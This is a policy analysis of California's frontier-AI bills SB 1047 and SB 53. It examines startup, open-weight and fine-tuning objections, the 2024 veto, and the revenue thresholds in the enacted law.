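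The most serious accusation was the founders' claim that developers could "go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software", because the bill required certificates under penalty of perjury. The June text required the chief technology officer or a more senior officer to sign a certificate every year describing the critical harms the model might reasonably cause, the risk that the safety protocol would fail to prevent them, and how the officer had checked that the company was complying. Perjury means knowingly making a false statement under oath. As Wiener pointed out, an honest mistake or a wrong prediction about how a model will behave is not perjury.

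The founders' claim was therefore false even for the companies the bill covered. It was further still from the truth for the founders who signed the letter, because anyone who had not trained a covered model had no certificate to sign.

Andreessen Horowitz (2024) made a better version of the objection in a letter to Wiener dated 2 August. The firm accepted that he was "generally correct" about purposeful conduct, but said that California's standard is wilfulness. It argued that officers would have to swear to inherently imprecise judgements, such as how large a harm a model might reasonably cause, and might later be accused of leaving out a danger. Lawyers would therefore tell them to list every conceivable danger, which would make the certificates useless. The essay *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* adds that leading researchers disagree about which safeguards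 are appropriate, so an officer might not know whether the company had complied.

This is a reasonable objection to the drafting, and Wiener's reply about good faith does not fully answer it. But the executives it protects work at companies that train frontier models. Andreessen Horowitz wrote that there was "no carve out for startups". This is literally true, because the bill classified developers by their models and not by their size, but its test for a covered model had nearly the same effect as a carve-out.

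The firm also complained that developers would have to certify risks before their products were commercially available, which seems to describe an earlier version of the bill. The 5 June text let developers swear, before training, that a model qualified for the exemption. The committee deleted that exemption later in June, partly because the California Chamber of Commerce had called it a catch-22, since a developer cannot test a model that does not exist yet. Under the amended text, the first certificate was due within 30 days after release.

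### Startups that raise more than $100 million

Andreessen Horowitz called the $100 million threshold "largely meaningless" because, it claimed, even early-stage AI startups "routinely" had training costs above that amount. As evidence, it said that many AI startups, including several in its own portfolio, had raised well over $100 million to pay for training.

SB 1047 based coverage on the compute and cost of training a single model, not on how much money a developer had raised. A startup's funding also pays for salaries, data, failed experiments, the computers that serve its customers, and usually more than one model. Even a startup that spent $100 million on a single run might have fallen short of the bill's compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP. At a rough estimate of $140 million for that much compute, $100 million buys only about 70% of it. At the lowest cost estimate Zvi cited, $100 million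 would buy about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, so the bill's dollar condition would decide whether the model was covered. Under either estimate, a startup would need to have raised far more than $100 million before a run of this size made sense.

No company seems to have met the test in the summer of 2024. Wiener wrote that no publicly released model had used 10^26 FLOP, and the committee estimated that the most advanced models had used roughly a tenth of that.

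As evidence that even well-funded startups have little money left for lawyers, the firm cited a news report that OpenAI might lose $5 billion that year. Both Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator owned stakes in OpenAI, according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. If "startup" includes OpenAI, the bill would have covered startups, but few readers of the founders' letter would have had OpenAI in mind.

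Wiener overstated his case too. He told the two firms that startups "aren't covered by the bill", but the bill did not exempt new companies that had raised billions of dollars to train frontier models. The first model known to pass 10^26 FLOP, Grok-3, came from xAI, a company less than two years old. Wiener could more accurately have said that the bill covered no startup that lacked the money to comply.

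Andreessen Horowitz also argued that cheaper computing would soon bring many startups over the threshold. It compared the bill to American export controls of the 1990s, which restricted sales of "supercomputers" based on operations per second and would now cover smartphones. This would be a strong argument against a threshold based on compute alone, but Wiener's bill, unlike those controls, also had a cost condition. Falling prices would therefore have taken models out of the bill's scope, and a startup could have come under it only by spending more.

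### The three models that already passed

The letter of 2 August claimed more specifically that "at least three existing models" already exceeded a threshold in the bill, 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The models were Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and, probably, OpenAI's GPT-4. Andreessen Horowitz then predicted that the number of covered models would at least triple within a year, based on training compute growing about 4.1 times a year.

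The clause the letter quoted applied to models "created by fine-tuning a covered model" with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, not to ordinary training runs. A developer had to start with a model that had passed both 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in training costs, then add nearly a third as much compute again. The letter compared the fine-tuning figure with the compute that the three companies had used to train their models from scratch. No covered model existed yet, so nobody could have fine-tuned one, and the correct number of covered models was zero, not three.

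Even if the claim had been right, it would not have supported the argument about startups, because two of the three models came from Google and Meta, and the third came from a company partnered with Microsoft.

The letter's argument about cost was stronger. The firm noted that the fine-tuning clause had no dollar minimum at the time, and 3 × 10^25 FLOP would have cost about $42 million if 10^26 cost $140 million. But the letter also claimed that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. The June text defined a developer as someone who trains a covered model, or fine-tunes one with enough compute to pass the threshold, so a startup that adapted a large model with less compute had none of a developer's duties.

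### A state agency that could move the line

Several opponents were more worried about the regulator than the thresholds. Daniel Jeffries, chief executive of the startup Kentaurus AI, told Fortune (2024) that nobody wanted "a small unelected board implementing vague safety standards on a whim". Andreessen Horowitz argued that the new Frontier Model Division could, starting in 2027, change the definition of a covered model with no "requirements or guardrails", and might extend it to startups.

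The June text gave the division power to update the FLOP figures, subject to loose but binding conditions. Each update had to reflect technological developments, the scientific literature and widely accepted standards, and apply to the models that posed the greatest risk of critical harm. The division would also have worked under a board with seats for the AI industry and the open-source community.

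The division could not change the $100 million figure. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the sum was "baked into" the definition, so that only a new law could alter it. Even if the division had lowered the compute threshold to 10^24 FLOP, the bill would not have covered any newly trained model that cost less than $100 million.

The fine-tuning clause, however, had no dollar threshold. In principle, the division could have set a much lower FLOP threshold for it, and a startup that fine-tuned a covered model might then have counted as a developer. The firm was right about this risk, which the August amendments removed by adding a permanent $10 million threshold for fine-tuning.

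In August, NetChoice and seven other industry and policy groups argued in a joint letter (NetChoice, 2024) that an "average market price" would be difficult or impossible to determine because cloud customers negotiate discounts and special terms. They said this would leave developers subject to "regulatory whim". The practical point is a good one, since published estimates of rental prices for similar chips differ by a factor of two, making the cost of a given training run uncertain by about as much. But the bill let developers make their own reasonable assessment of the price. The uncertainty would also have affected only companies spending close to $100 million on a single training run, not the thousands of startups spending far less.

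### Liability and leaving California

The two sides also disagreed about lawsuits. Wiener said any developer, large or small, could already be sued if its model contributed to harm. He said his bill was much narrower because under it the Attorney General could sue only if a developer had neglected its safety duties "and if a catastrophe then occurs".

He was wrong about the last part, since the committee's analysis shows that the Attorney General could also have acted on an imminent risk or threat to public safety. The sponsors' account of the August changes implies that the state could previously have sought fines even without any harm.

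Andreessen Horowitz replied that existing liability is limited, since a contract between developer and user usually bars claims for purely economic loss. This has little bearing on the harms in the bill, because people injured by a biological weapon, or the owners of a sabotaged power grid, would rarely have a contract with the company that trained the model.

A better argument against the bill concerned startups it did not cover. A court could have ordered a developer to shut down or delete a covered model, and businesses built on that model might suddenly have lost access. This could have happened only after harm or an imminent threat, so it would probably have been rare. Still, it is the clearest way the bill might have hurt a small company that had never trained a large model.

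The founders had also warned that developers would have a reason to leave California, because companies elsewhere would be free of the rules. Wiener answered that the bill applied to anyone doing business in the state, wherever they had their headquarters. Andreessen Horowitz said the text contained no such condition. The firm seems to have been right about the wording, and a court might have had to decide how far the bill extended. But a large developer would have gained little by moving its headquarters if it still wanted Californian customers.

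### Which large companies opposed the bill

The campaign extended beyond the two investors. Andreessen Horowitz set up a website, stopsb1047.com, with a form letter for Californians to send to their representatives. The venture investors' trade association, NVCA (2024), wrote to the Assembly's Appropriations Committee on 6 August on behalf of investors and the entrepreneurs they support. Its letter cited more than 4,200 Californian AI startups that had raised money since 2020. None of those startups is known to have trained a covered model by then.

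Supporters pointed to a poll in which 77% of likely voters backed the bill. The Center for AI Safety commissioned the poll, so the result deserves some caution.

Google, IBM and Meta objected to the bill, although the investors presented it as a way for the market leaders to keep out rivals. Transformer reported that an Assembly analysis listed Google as opposed unless the legislature amended the bill, IBM as fully opposed, and Meta as having "concerns". No Big Tech company had publicly supported the bill when it was on its way to the Appropriations Committee. Google claimed in a letter that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, according to Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024), and Meta wrote that it would deter innovation.

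Transformer reported that Apple, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic had either lobbied against the bill themselves or belonged to groups that did, such as TechNet, the Consumer Technology Association and Chamber of Progress. It acknowledged that members do not always share their trade group's position, so membership is much weaker evidence of a company's opposition than the letters from Google and Meta.

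These groups used startups as an argument against the bill. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* claimed that the bill "discriminates against AI startup developers". Engine, the American startup association, later signed the joint letter asking for a veto, as did Chamber of Progress and NetChoice.

Andreessen Horowitz wrote that the bill had drawn concern from "nearly every major developer and investor in the AI ecosystem". In the same letter, it warned that the bill's certificates would handicap entrepreneurs "to the benefit of big tech". Both could be true if the bill hurt large companies but hurt their small rivals more, but it would not have covered the small rivals. The simpler explanation for the large companies' opposition is that the duties would have fallen on them.

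### The amendments of 15 August

Wiener made many concessions in August, which Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund summarised for the sponsors in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The amendments removed the penalty of perjury and the Frontier Model Division, and moved the division's main tasks to the existing Government Operations Agency. The state could seek fines only for violations that caused harm or an imminent risk. Developers would have to take "reasonable care", a familiar standard in injury law, instead of providing "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe, and would no longer have to specify their tests before training began.

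In return, developers would have to publish their safety protocols and audit reports, with redactions. Previously they would have sent them only to the division.

Startup advocates had asked for several of these changes, but most of the benefit went to the companies with covered models. The fines and the perjury penalty for false certificates would have applied only to those companies and their officers. The main gain for smaller firms was the fine-tuning threshold.

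An earlier version of the bill required developers of covered models and operators of large computing clusters to publish uniform prices, and barred them from unlawful discrimination. Deleting these requirements may have hurt startups, since small customers cannot negotiate the discounts that large ones get. But Calvin says that startups as well as larger companies objected to the requirements because of unintended consequences.

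On 12 September, the venture association asked Newsom to veto the bill. In its letter, it still warned of high compliance costs and "significant liability risks" across "the entire AI ecosystem" (NVCA, 2024). By then, a company had duties as a developer only if it spent more than $100 million on compute to train a covered model, or more than $10 million to fine-tune one. According to Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill*, the opponents also included former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi and other members of California's congressional delegation.

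### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he wrote that the central question was whether the threshold should depend on cost and compute or on "the system's actual risks regardless of these factors" (Newsom, 2024). The message does not mention startups, perjury or the cost of compliance for small companies.

Newsom mainly objected that SB 1047 covered too few models. He argued that by applying only to the largest and most expensive ones, the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller and more specialised models might prove equally or even more dangerous. Zvi put this passage in bold in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* and told his readers to read it again.

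Newsom objected that the thresholds left out small developers, which is nearly the opposite of the two investors' argument in the letters that the thresholds would bring them in. Suppose a startup trains a model for designing proteins with 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the compute threshold. SB 1047 would not have applied to it, but a law that followed the governor's reasoning might, if the model could help someone make a dangerous virus.

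Newsom's second objection was closer to Andreessen Horowitz's case for regulating the use of AI and not its development. He wrote that the bill took no account of whether a system was "deployed in high-risk environments", made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even a large system's most basic functions. But if Ball and Ramakrishnan are right about rules on use, this reasoning, like his first objection, would lead to more duties for startups.

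Newsom's veto message may not give all his reasons. He also mentioned the danger of "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement", and he was under pressure from Google, Meta, venture investors and senior members of his own party. It is hard to know how much each of these influenced him. Although the campaign got the veto it wanted, nothing in the message shows that Newsom had been persuaded that the bill covered startups.

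Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and said a state law might well be justified if Congress did nothing. He announced the same day that leading experts would help the state with its next steps, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). In the resulting 2025 report, Bommasani and colleagues still preferred compute, one of the two tests Newsom had criticised, to monetary cost.

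## SB 1047: open-weight developers and the fine-tuning threshold

SB 1047's cost threshold kept almost every startup from having duties under the bill, but it did not protect the supply of open-weight models that many startups depend on. A startup can download one of these models, fine-tune it on its own data and sell the result without paying for a large training run. If a law discourages the model's developer from releasing the weights, the startup loses access to the model, even though the startup has no duties under that law.

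Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, made this argument to Wiener in an August 2024 letter, which the committee's Democrats published. She wrote that smaller companies have advanced models because bigger companies "have made them available", not because they can afford to develop them. According to Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*, critics expected Meta in particular to hold back future releases.

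Opponents of SB 1047 worried about its effect on future open models. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, its largest open model that year, with less than 40% of the bill's compute threshold. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California Bill SB 1047*, which opposed the bill, acknowledged that it "would not ban any existing open-source model", but called it a gradual phasing out of open models near the frontier.

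### Who answers for a modified copy

The developer of a covered model was also responsible for its "derivatives". AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an archived copy of the bill as the legislature passed it, lists these as exact copies, copies modified by means other than fine-tuning, copies with limited fine-tuning, and copies combined with other software. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model heavily enough became the developer of a new covered model and took on all of a developer's duties.

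The Senate's version set no limit on the original developer's responsibility for derivatives. Zvi thought it could have made anyone who released weights liable for unrelated models that others later trained on top of theirs. On 5 June, Wiener transferred responsibility to anyone who fine-tuned a model using more than 25% of its original training compute. Two weeks later, the Assembly's privacy committee replaced that share with a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

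Both figures were far above the amount of fine-tuning that can change how a model behaves, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in its analysis. The committee cited leaked and possibly unreliable figures that put GPT-4's training data at 13 trillion tokens, and OpenAI's guidance that a model's behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. The first amount is about 65 million times the second. The original developer would have had to guarantee a model's safety up to the fine-tuning threshold, and the committee wrote that "it is not clear that this is possible".

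Jeremy Howard, a researcher who helped develop the standard method of fine-tuning language models, gave an example in *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024). He compared the Chinese model Qwen 2 72B with Dolphin, a version that other developers had fine-tuned for about 0.03% of the original training time. Qwen repeated the Chinese government's positions on Taiwan and the detention camps in Xinjiang, while Dolphin called Taiwan a sovereign state with disputed status and described reports of torture in the camps. If the same share applied to a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, the fine-tuning would take 3 × 10^22 FLOP, a thousandth of the committee's threshold, and cost about $42,000, based on the earlier rough estimate of $140 million for the full run.

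The threshold therefore involved a trade-off between two things that open-source advocates wanted. A low threshold would have relieved Meta of responsibility for other people's changes sooner, but it would also have made small companies into developers who needed audits and safety plans. In an objection the committee printed, Chamber of Progress complained that the bill treated derivatives too gently and would entrench the largest companies' models at the expense of new ones.

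### The shutdown duty

Before training a covered model, a developer had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of it. Open-source developers feared that this would force them to build a remote off switch into models that anyone could download. The AI Alliance, an association for open AI development, pointed out in May that developers lose control of a model once a third party has a copy (AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*).

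Zvi had always read the shutdown duty as covering only computers under the developer's control, and the 5 June amendments made this explicit. The committee then simplified the definition so that a developer could build the shutdown capability into the hardware used to train or run a model. Its version covered derivatives only if the developer controlled them. It did not state the same limit for the covered model itself, which left some doubt, but the bill defined an unmodified copy as a derivative, so the duty did not extend to a copy on a startup's own servers. The final text applied the limit to both the covered model and its derivatives.

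Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li made SB 1047's "kill switch" requirement one of her main objections to the bill. In *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm*, Li (2024) argued that programmers would hesitate to build on models that someone else might delete. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus correctly replied in *Dear Fei-Fei* that the requirement did not apply to open models once they had left the original developer's control.

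A court order against the developer was a separate risk. The August amendments removed the explicit mention of shutdown and deletion as remedies, according to Calvin, although a judge could still have issued an injunction. Even then, a startup with its own copy of the weights would have been safer than one renting access to a closed model, because stopping the developer's servers does not affect copies elsewhere. Zvi thought the exception was a mistake because nobody could switch off an open model that turned out to be dangerous.

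In the final text, the duties to protect models against theft and misuse and to report safety incidents also applied only to models under the developer's control. But the duties most relevant to releasing a model had no such limit. The developer had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives would cause a critical harm, and could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained. This was a more serious problem for open-weight developers than the shutdown duty, but it got less attention.

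### Who objected, and for whom

IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance with more than 50 founding members and collaborators, according to the alliance. They included Oracle, Dell, the chipmakers AMD and Intel, and the model developer Stability AI, as well as NASA, CERN, the Linux Foundation, and universities such as Yale and Berkeley. With such a mixed group, membership is little indication of what each member thought of SB 1047, but IBM and Meta had both objected to the bill in their own names.

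The Alliance's statement from May has the clearest version of the argument about startups. Smaller companies often rely on open models from larger ones, it argued, and compliance costs might discourage the larger companies from releasing them. It cited more than a million downloads of Meta's Llama 3 and over 600 derivative models on Hugging Face's website. The Alliance preferred that the law regulate applications of AI, but if the bill kept its structure, it wanted three changes:

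- **A workable exemption for safe models.** The committee deleted the exemption altogether.
- **Duties only where the developer has control.** The legislature did this for shutdown, security and incident reports, but not for safeguards or the decision to release.
- **Exceptions for open source throughout the bill.** The legislature did not add them.

Meta had the most to gain from the second and third changes. In its letter to Wiener, it complained of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Meta also objected that developers could be responsible for how others used their technology, Government Technology reported. Relieving Meta of that responsibility would have helped the startups that use Llama too, so in this case their interests largely coincided with Meta's.

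People and groups that were not going to train a covered model made similar objections. Mozilla (2024), which makes the Firefox browser and belongs to a nonprofit foundation, wrote to Wiener on 8 August with EleutherAI and Hugging Face. EleutherAI is the most clearly non-commercial of the three. Hugging Face is a company and was a founding member of the AI Alliance. The three organizations compared an open model to a word processor, whose developer cannot promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. They also objected to having to name tests that would provide reasonable assurance about derivatives.

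The three organisations wanted a clearer standard of care, a requirement that the state agency consult them when updating the thresholds, and a broader definition of open source that included models released with legal restrictions. Unlike the AI Alliance, they did not ask for a general exception for open source. They praised the bill's plan for a public computing cluster and described themselves as "strong proponents of effective AI regulation". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights nonprofit, had similarly registered in June as supporting the bill if amended.

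Howard went further, proposing that the law cover deployment, meaning the running of a system that people or other software can use, but not the release of weights. He argued that a model on a disk is a list of numbers and can only cause harm when someone runs it. His proposal would have completely solved the open-source problem. But, as he acknowledged, nobody can stop people from fine-tuning weights once they are public, so the law would only work if whoever ran a dangerous version obeyed it. That is reasonable to expect of a medical startup but not of a group trying to make a weapon, which is the case the bill was written for.

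Li is harder to classify. She wrote as an academic and warned that the bill would harm universities and "little tech". She accepted that academic models fell below the threshold, but thought greater public investment could push them above it. Crossing it would require a university to spend over $100 million on one training run. The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out in *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* that Li had founded a billion-dollar AI startup backed by Andreessen Horowitz, and that neither Fortune, which published her article, nor the members of Congress who cited it mentioned this. Her role in the startup does not refute her arguments, but it matters to anyone who cites her as an independent expert.

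Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who runs the online teaching company DeepLearning.AI, argued in *Blenders Versus Bombs* that no developer could ensure that other people would never misuse its model. In *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, he warned that the new Frontier Model Division could change the fine-tuning threshold as it liked, so even small teams would need to hire an auditor. He added that open-source contributors without revenue could not pay for the lawyers and lobbyists to deal with it.

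### The $10 million amendment and a $2 million startup

The amendments of 15 August answered Ng's second objection. A person who spent less than $10 million on compute to fine-tune a covered model was no longer a developer and had no obligations. The state agency could still change the FLOP figure for fine-tuning, but not the dollar amount. Calvin describes two further protections. Earlier fine-tuning by others no longer counted towards a company's total, which matters because a startup may not know how much fine-tuning an open model has already had. The original developer was also responsible only for harms its own model caused or "materially enabled".

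Suppose Meta had released an open-weight model trained with 10^26 FLOP at a cost of $140 million, and a startup spent $2 million on compute to adapt it for summarising medical records. At $2 per chip-hour and 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second:

- $2 million ÷ $2 = 1 million chip-hours
- 1 million chip-hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10^14 ≈ 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP

| Version (2024) | When the fine-tuner became responsible | Where the startup stood |
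|---|---|---|
| Senate, May | Never | Not responsible |
| 5 June | Above 25% of the original compute | At about 6% of the threshold |
| Assembly privacy committee, June | From 3 × 10^25 FLOP | At about 5% of the threshold |
| 15 August | From 3 × 10^25 FLOP, if the fine-tuning also cost more than $10 million | At about 5% of the compute threshold and 20% of the cost threshold |

The startup would not have been a developer under the thresholds written into any version of the bill. Before the amendment, however, the agency could have lowered the fine-tuning threshold from 2027, for example to 10^24 FLOP. The startup would then have needed a safety protocol, an annual certificate and, from 2028, an outside auditor. This was unlikely, because the agency would have had to justify such a low figure by the risk of critical harm, but a small company could not rule it out. After the amendment, no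 decision by the agency could have made the startup a developer.

At 2024 prices, the new $10 million threshold made no immediate difference because fine-tuning with 3 × 10^25 FLOP already cost about $42 million. It would have mattered if the agency had lowered the FLOP figure or if computing prices had fallen by about three-quarters.

Meta's position in this example changed much less. It had to take "reasonable care" instead of providing "reasonable assurance", and could argue that its model had not materially helped whoever caused the harm. But before releasing the model, it still had to test how modifications might make it dangerous. The final wording also appears to contain a drafting error. It counts a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost *more* than $10 million. Read literally, the startup's copy was not a fine-tuned derivative, and Meta might have escaped responsibility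 for the cheapest and most common modifications. A court would probably have resisted that reading because it would have defeated much of the bill's purpose.

### What the critics did next

According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), Wiener presented the $10 million threshold and the restriction to models "controlled by the developer" as answers to the open-source community's concerns. These provisions almost completely addressed the concern about small fine-tuners, but they did not remove the original developer's liability, which Ng, Li, Lofgren and Meta had all attacked.

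It is uncertain how much that liability would have reduced open releases. Li wrote that the bill held the original developer liable "in the event of misuse", but the duty covered only critical harms and excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere. A developer whose tests showed that a model gave little help in causing such harms could have released it. The liability was a real problem for more capable models, because anyone could remove a model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars, and its developer would have had to judge the risk as if it had none. Zvi argued that freeing developers from responsibility after any fine-tuning would amount to having no rules for open models, and this seems right for the most dangerous ones. Mark Lemley, a law professor interviewed in Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?*, acknowledged that the changes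 reduced the harm to open source but still expected compliance to be "a significant burden".

The main critics did not change their position. The AI Alliance issued a second statement while Newsom was considering the bill, saying its concerns from May "remain" and that the bill would limit startups' access to advanced models. The statement did not mention the $10 million threshold. After the veto, Ng wrote "We won!" in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* and thanked Li, Hugging Face's chief executive Clément Delangue, Meta's Yann LeCun, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan. Mozilla and EleutherAI had written a week before the amendments, so their letter does not show what they thought of the final bill.

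The legislature had softened the original developer's liability but not removed it, so critics who had objected to that liability were consistent in continuing to oppose the bill. The following June, the AI Alliance (2025) wrote to New York's legislative leaders to oppose the RAISE Act, again objecting to liability for uses that developers cannot control.

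## SB 53: how California came to a $500 million revenue test

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked three people to lead a working group on frontier AI: Fei-Fei Li, who had publicly criticised the bill; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. The group published a draft report in March 2025 and the final version in June. The report took no position on any bill, but Wiener based his next bill, SB 53, on its recommendations, and his opponents quoted the report against him.

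### What the working group advised

Bommasani and colleagues, who wrote the report, preferred training compute to cost or company size, except in rules meant to shelter young companies. But they did not fully endorse compute, concluding that if lawmakers used it at all, it would work best as an easy first filter for finding developers who might need closer scrutiny.

They also doubted that any single number would be enough. They pointed to the EU AI Act as more flexible, since the Commission can consider factors other than compute and a scientific panel can alert it to risky models below the threshold. They wanted lawmakers to be able to replace the measure as well as update the figure.

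The report compares thresholds by how early a developer can tell whether a law covers it, how easily the quantity can be measured, and whether outsiders can verify it. Revenue does fairly well by these standards, since a company knows the figure at the start of each year and the state can check its accounts. The public usually can't check them if the company is private. A revenue test therefore does better under the report's criteria than under its general advice.

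### From compute alone to $100 million

The Senate passed SB 53 by 37 votes to 0 in May 2025, before the bill contained most of its duties for developers. Wiener added those on 8 July, a few weeks after the working group's final report. The new text defined a "large developer" as anyone who had trained, or started to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 FLOP. It had no condition on cost or revenue, so a startup with no sales would have had the same duties as Google if it used that much compute.

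Wiener had already dealt with one of the main complaints about SB 1047, that a state agency could lower the thresholds until they covered startups. From 2027, the Attorney General could redefine "large developer", but only to cover "well-resourced large developers at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". The legislature would have to pass a new law to cover smaller developers, even if the Attorney General thought they were dangerous.

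A week later, Wiener agreed to amendments under which a developer also needed more than $100 million in gross revenue in the previous year to count as large, according to *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for the hearing on 16 July. In its summary, the committee wrote that the aim was "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups", but it later presented the condition as a response to the working group's doubts about compute. The first explanation fits the working group's advice much better, because the group had accepted size tests for protecting startups but had not suggested revenue as a remedy for the weaknesses of compute.

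The committee traced the $100 million figure to Anthropic, which had mentioned it in a proposal for transparency rules published on 7 July. The first figure that protected startups from SB 53 therefore came from an incumbent whose own revenue already exceeded it, not from a startup group.

The July amendments also made the bill stricter for the companies it still covered. They added annual outside audits from 2030 and fines of up to $10 million for repeat violations that knowingly put lives at risk. They also required developers to count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good answers) towards the 10^26 total.

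### The rise to $500 million

On 5 September, Wiener amended the bill on the Assembly floor so heavily that the committee had to hear it again. The changes raised the revenue condition from $100 million to $500 million, a figure that New York later copied. They also created lighter duties for frontier developers below the new threshold.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its analysis for the second hearing on 11 September, listed the higher figure among several changes made "to address opposition concerns", but did not name anyone who had asked for it. Wiener told the hearing that he had "worked intensively with stakeholders including the administration", according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). Adam Billen of Encode, a youth-led advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, also described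 negotiations with the governor's administration and stakeholders. He said they had dealt with "good faith concerns about large developers". Neither explained why the figure should be $500 million.

None of the opponents asked for a higher revenue figure in their published letters. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations objected to any size test, both before and after the change. So the public record shows that the $500 million figure emerged from talks involving the governor's office, but not who proposed it. A startup group or investor may have asked for it privately, or the governor's staff may have suggested it.

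Raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million helped challengers, but only very well-funded ones. It made a difference only to companies that had trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and had revenue between those two figures. At the earlier rough estimate of $140 million for a run of that size, a company near the bottom of this range would spend more on one training run than its annual revenue, so it would have to rely mainly on investors' money. Google, Microsoft and Meta gained nothing, because their revenue was far above both figures.

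The rest of the September package mostly helped the companies that remained above the line:

- Wiener dropped the independent audits and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.
- The duties now applied only to a developer's frontier models, and no longer to its smaller foundation models.
- Companies could send their assessments of risks from internal use to the state confidentially, and did not have to publish them.
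- Some safety incidents counted only if they had caused actual harm.

The table shows how three hypothetical developers would have fared, assuming that each had trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP.

| Version (2025) | $50 million revenue | $300 million revenue | $2 billion revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 July | All duties | All duties | All duties |
| Committee amendments, 16 July | No duties | All duties | All duties |
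| 5 September and final law | Basic duties | Basic duties | All duties |

The smallest of the three companies was worse off in September than in July, because the committee's version of the bill had not covered it and the final version gave it a few obligations. Billen counted these new requirements for small developers among the achievements of the negotiations. The company with $300 million in revenue clearly benefited most.

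### What each tier has to do

The final law defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 FLOP. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year (Mayer Brown, 2025).

| Duty | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
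| Transparency report when releasing a model | Contact details, release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions | Also summaries of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
| Safety framework | None | Publish it, follow it and review it every year |
| Serious safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Same |
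| Risks from using models internally | None | Send the state a summary, normally every three months |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation against staff who report serious dangers | Also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel |
| Maximum civil penalty | None specified | $1 million per violation |

The law centres on the safety framework, in which a company must explain how it assesses and reduces "catastrophic risk". This means a risk that its model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law does not specify which tests to run or what level of risk is acceptable, but a large developer can face fines for failing to follow its own framework.

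The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) describes a penalty clause that covers only large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that failed to publish its transparency report would break the law but face no fine under that clause. The report is a short list of facts that most developers publish anyway, and a model card (the technical summary that usually accompanies a release) can serve as the report. Andreessen Horowitz's roadmap for federal legislation proposes requiring similar disclosures from developers of base models.

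The rule on affiliates stops a large company from avoiding the main duties by putting its AI work into a small subsidiary. A laboratory that earns $20 million a year and belongs to a group that earns $3 billion might have fallen below the threshold in the July text, which counted only the revenue of the "person" who trained the model. Under the final text, it is a large frontier developer. The revenue of a venture firm or cloud company with a minority stake would probably not count, because "affiliate" in American business law usually means a company under common control.

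The test uses the previous year's revenue, so it takes effect late for companies that grow quickly. A developer that earned $300 million in 2025 and $3 billion in 2026 would not be a large frontier developer until January 2027. The delay could matter because revenue in this industry can multiply within a year, although the developer would have the basic duties in the meantime.

SB 53 also protects startups that adapt other companies' models, without SB 1047's elaborate fine-tuning threshold. The definition in the committee's analysis depends on the computing power that the developer itself "has used, or intends to use". A startup that spent $2 million fine-tuning an open-weight model would use about a seventieth of SB 53's threshold. The law also does not make the original developer responsible for every modified copy. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*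 notes that the law "does not impose downstream liability" on developers. The main reason to fear that SB 1047 would cut off the supply of open models therefore does not apply to SB 53.

Startups also gained the prospect of cheaper computing. The bill kept SB 1047's plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that Wiener presented as a way for small innovators to afford compute. But the law only sets up a group to design the cluster, with the design due by January 2027, and only if the legislature provides the money.

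Only the legislature can now change the thresholds, which fully answers the old objection that unelected officials might do so. The September amendments removed the Attorney General's power to revise them and required the Department of Technology to recommend updates every year from 2027. The department may suggest tests based on what models can do, as the working group had wanted.

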